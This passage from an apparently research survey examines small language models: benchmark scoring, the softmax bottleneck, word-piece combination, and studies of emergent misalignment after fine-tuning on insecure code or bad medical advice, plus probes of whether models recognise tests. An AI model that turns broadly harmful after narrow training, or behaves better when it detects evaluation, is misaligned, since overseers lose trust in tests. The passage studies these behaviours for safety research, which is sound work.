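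Scores also depend on the method used to get an answer from the model. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Meta reports 33% for the base Llama-3.2-1B and 59% for the instruction-tuned version, using different prompts. Armstrong and colleagues got only 37% from the tuned model's answer probabilities, so its correctness direction may have failed on ARC partly because this method missed knowledge the model has. Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 11.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Guessing would score 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Qwen warns that the 2B model is prone to endless reasoning loops.

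The gap nearly disappears on some tasks. Llama-3.2-1B scores 41.6 at rewriting text and the 3B model scores 40.1, but this test measures word overlap with a reference text, which may miss differences in quality.

The list of missing abilities also changes as training improves. Qwen3.5-2B scored higher than Qwen3-4B-2507, an older model twice its size, on two tool-use tests (43.6 against 39.9 on BFCL-V4, and 48.8 against 43.2 on TAU2-Bench). It is therefore a better choice than Llama-3.2-1B for studying tool use, although its public SAEs are for the base version and may not work on the tuned one.

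### The output layer as a bottleneck

A small model can also fail because its last step cannot express what the earlier layers have computed. To score the possible next tokens, the model multiplies its final activation h, a vector of d numbers, by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = Wh

If the final hidden state h has few dimensions (a small d), the model can't produce some sets of probabilities, whatever the value of h. For example, with d = 1 and three tokens whose output weights are −1, 0 and 1, a positive h makes the third token the most likely and a negative h makes the first the most likely, but no value of h makes the second the most likely. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns scores into probabilities.

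Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, connected the bottleneck to a decline late in training. Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters first got better at predicting text, then got worse. Pythia-160M's accuracy on a set of science questions, for example, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the end. The output matrix had been growing more evenly spread across its available directions, but at about the same time as the decline, a few directions abruptly came to dominate.

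To find the width at which the bottleneck matters, the team froze several trained models and gave each a new output matrix restricted to r independent directions. Predictions became noticeably worse once r fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. This is good evidence that a narrow output layer worsens predictions by itself, because the rest of each model stayed the same. The link to the decline late in training is less certain, because the evidence for it is mainly that the two changes happen together.

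GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, clearly below this width of about 1,000. Gemma 3 1B has 1,152, only 15% above it, and Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048. Godey and colleagues tested neither of these two larger models. Gemma 3 1B may be more constrained than its width suggests, because its vocabulary has 262,000 entries, about five times as many as Pythia's. There is no sharp limit. The team estimated from simple statistics of word sequences that a matrix would need 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions to reproduce next-token probabilities almost exactly, but much narrower models still predict text well.

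The main consequence for work on intermediate layers is that a narrow model may represent a distinction halfway through the network but be unable to use it fully at the output. Researchers using the smallest Pythia models can avoid the late decline by choosing an earlier checkpoint, since all the checkpoints are public.

### Combining word pieces into words

A model has to combine the pieces of a split word in its early layers, a stage that Lad and colleagues call detokenization. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process for English words in Llama2-7B to layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece's embedding.

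Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, compared how well Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters combine the pieces of a split word. They ran a word through the model, took the activation at each piece in each layer, and inserted each activation into a second prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. If the model wrote out the whole word, or a longer fragment ending at that piece, they counted the pieces as combined. In one example, a model received "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la". It had formed "Lay" by the first layer and the full name by the fifth.

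The team then added the recovered words and fragments to the vocabulary and measured how many fewer tokens a text needed. In four languages with non-Latin scripts and little training data, the reduction grew with model size, except for the 4B model, which fell below the trend. Mehta and colleagues suspect that this model tended to start reasoning when it should have repeated the word.

The measure may partly reflect how well a model follows the second prompt. A model with more layers also gets more attempts at each word. The results are consistent with small models combining word pieces less well, but they do not establish how much less, and they may not apply to English. The problem is largest for languages such as Odia, which needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content in the Qwen3 tokenizer. In such a language, a 1B-class model may have no latent for a word's meaning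 because it never assembled the word.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A small model that did the same would be very useful to researchers, who could train it many times and examine every layer.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, then gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A separate model rated the completions from 0 to 10. Comparing the two copies' ratings isolates the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

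Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Three other models did so in one of the two. The smallest models hardly changed, and across the open models and GPT-4o the effect correlated with size (r = 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which found low rates of misalignment throughout and no significant trend with size.

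These results do not rule out misalignment in small models, which might have needed more than the roughly 40 training steps each model had. In the large models, misalignment appeared late, after they had learned on average 93% of the coding task. The training data mattered even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became more misaligned, though larger ones still changed more (r = 0.90). Medical advice is therefore the more promising choice for an experiment at one billion parameters. However, it is a weaker test of breadth, because many of the 240 sentences concern safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the medical training data.

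Small models may respond differently to the same training. Syed's models, for example, put code into unrelated answers. A direction that stops this may control a tendency to write code and have little to do with harmful intentions.

Even a successful reproduction needs careful controls. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little further training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of this reversal disappeared once the team controlled for response length. Abrupt internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany the misaligned behaviour, so a researcher who finds such a change in a small model still needs to measure what the model does.

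### Recognising a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during the test than afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) looked for signs of this ability in models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, the researchers used 203 contrasting examples to find a direction that separates testing from ordinary use. They then scored 400 new prompts along this direction and calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

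They reported that the best layer's distance from 0.5 grew with model size according to a power law. But they left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the power law, and Gemma 3 27B was an outlier. As with the sparse probes on Pythia, taking the best layer also favours larger models.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5, and found no such law. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. The table shows six of the models.

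| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of the best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |

Llama-3.2-1B had the strongest internal signal of the 11 models, but its answers were no better than guessing, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Gemma 2 2B answered most accurately. Small models can therefore differ in whether their answers reflect the information they contain.

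The result for Qwen2.5-14B points to word choice, a simpler explanation than Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the difference more abstractly and so make it available in earlier layers. Manek measured the residual stream as it enters each layer, and a depth of 2% in this 48-layer model is the entrance to the first layer. The stream there contains only the token embeddings, so the score can depend only on which words are in the prompt. If word choice alone can produce an AUROC of 0.754, most of the scores in the table are poor evidence that a model recognises a test. Llama-3.2-1B's 0.873 is higher and comes from an intermediate layer, but it too needs to be compared with the score of a classifier that sees only a list of each prompt's words. That comparison would show how much of the signal remains to be explained.

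A model's ability to detect a test is a concern because the model might then behave differently, but neither study tested whether this happens. Both studies also scored directions by how far their AUROC was from 0.5, so they treated an AUROC of 0.3 the same as 0.7 and counted a direction that ranks the prompts backwards as a success.

### Absent, produced differently or produced the same way

A smaller model may lack a behaviour that a large model shows, produce it by a different mechanism, or produce it by the same one. Each possibility requires different evidence.

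To show that a behaviour is absent, researchers should try several prompt formats, give worked examples, and test each step separately. They can then fine-tune the model briefly. If a few dozen examples bring out the behaviour, the model probably had most of the necessary mechanism already, but if it takes thousands, the training may have created it. A successful probe is not enough to show that the behaviour is present, as Llama-3.2-1B's answers about tests illustrate.

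If both models show the behaviour, researchers can compare them on problems that both solve. Given their scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, Llama-3.2-1B and the 3B model must have between about 290 and 590 solved problems in common. These will tend to be the easier ones, so a mechanism the models share on them may not extend to problems that only the larger model can solve.

A correct answer doesn't show which mechanism a model used. Two models might both add 47 and 38 to get 85, one by carrying a 1 and the other by recalling a similar sum from its training text. The model that recalls sums should do worse on rare ones, while the model that carries should do equally well on them but sometimes be wrong by exactly 10 because it drops the carry. If researchers find a latent for the carry in the small model, they can remove its counterpart in the large one and check whether the answer drops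 to 75.

Grammatical number is one of the few cases with evidence of this kind, because Solinsky and Pakhomov's interventions had similar effects in Pythia-70M and two much larger models. This supports the idea that the models share a mechanism for marking the subject as plural, though they could differ in how they carry that information to the verb. The evidence from French neurons in the Pythia models is more ambiguous. Removing one has a smaller effect in a larger model, which could mean that the larger model uses a different mechanism or spreads the same one over more neurons.

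To study emergent misalignment, a team could fine-tune a 1B-class model and a much larger one on the same bad medical advice, and fine-tune control copies on sound advice of the same length. If the small model becomes misaligned on questions unrelated to health, the team could look for a direction that reverses the change and map it to the large model. The mapped direction would have to reduce the large model's misalignment much more than random directions of the same length do, without making its answers incoherent.
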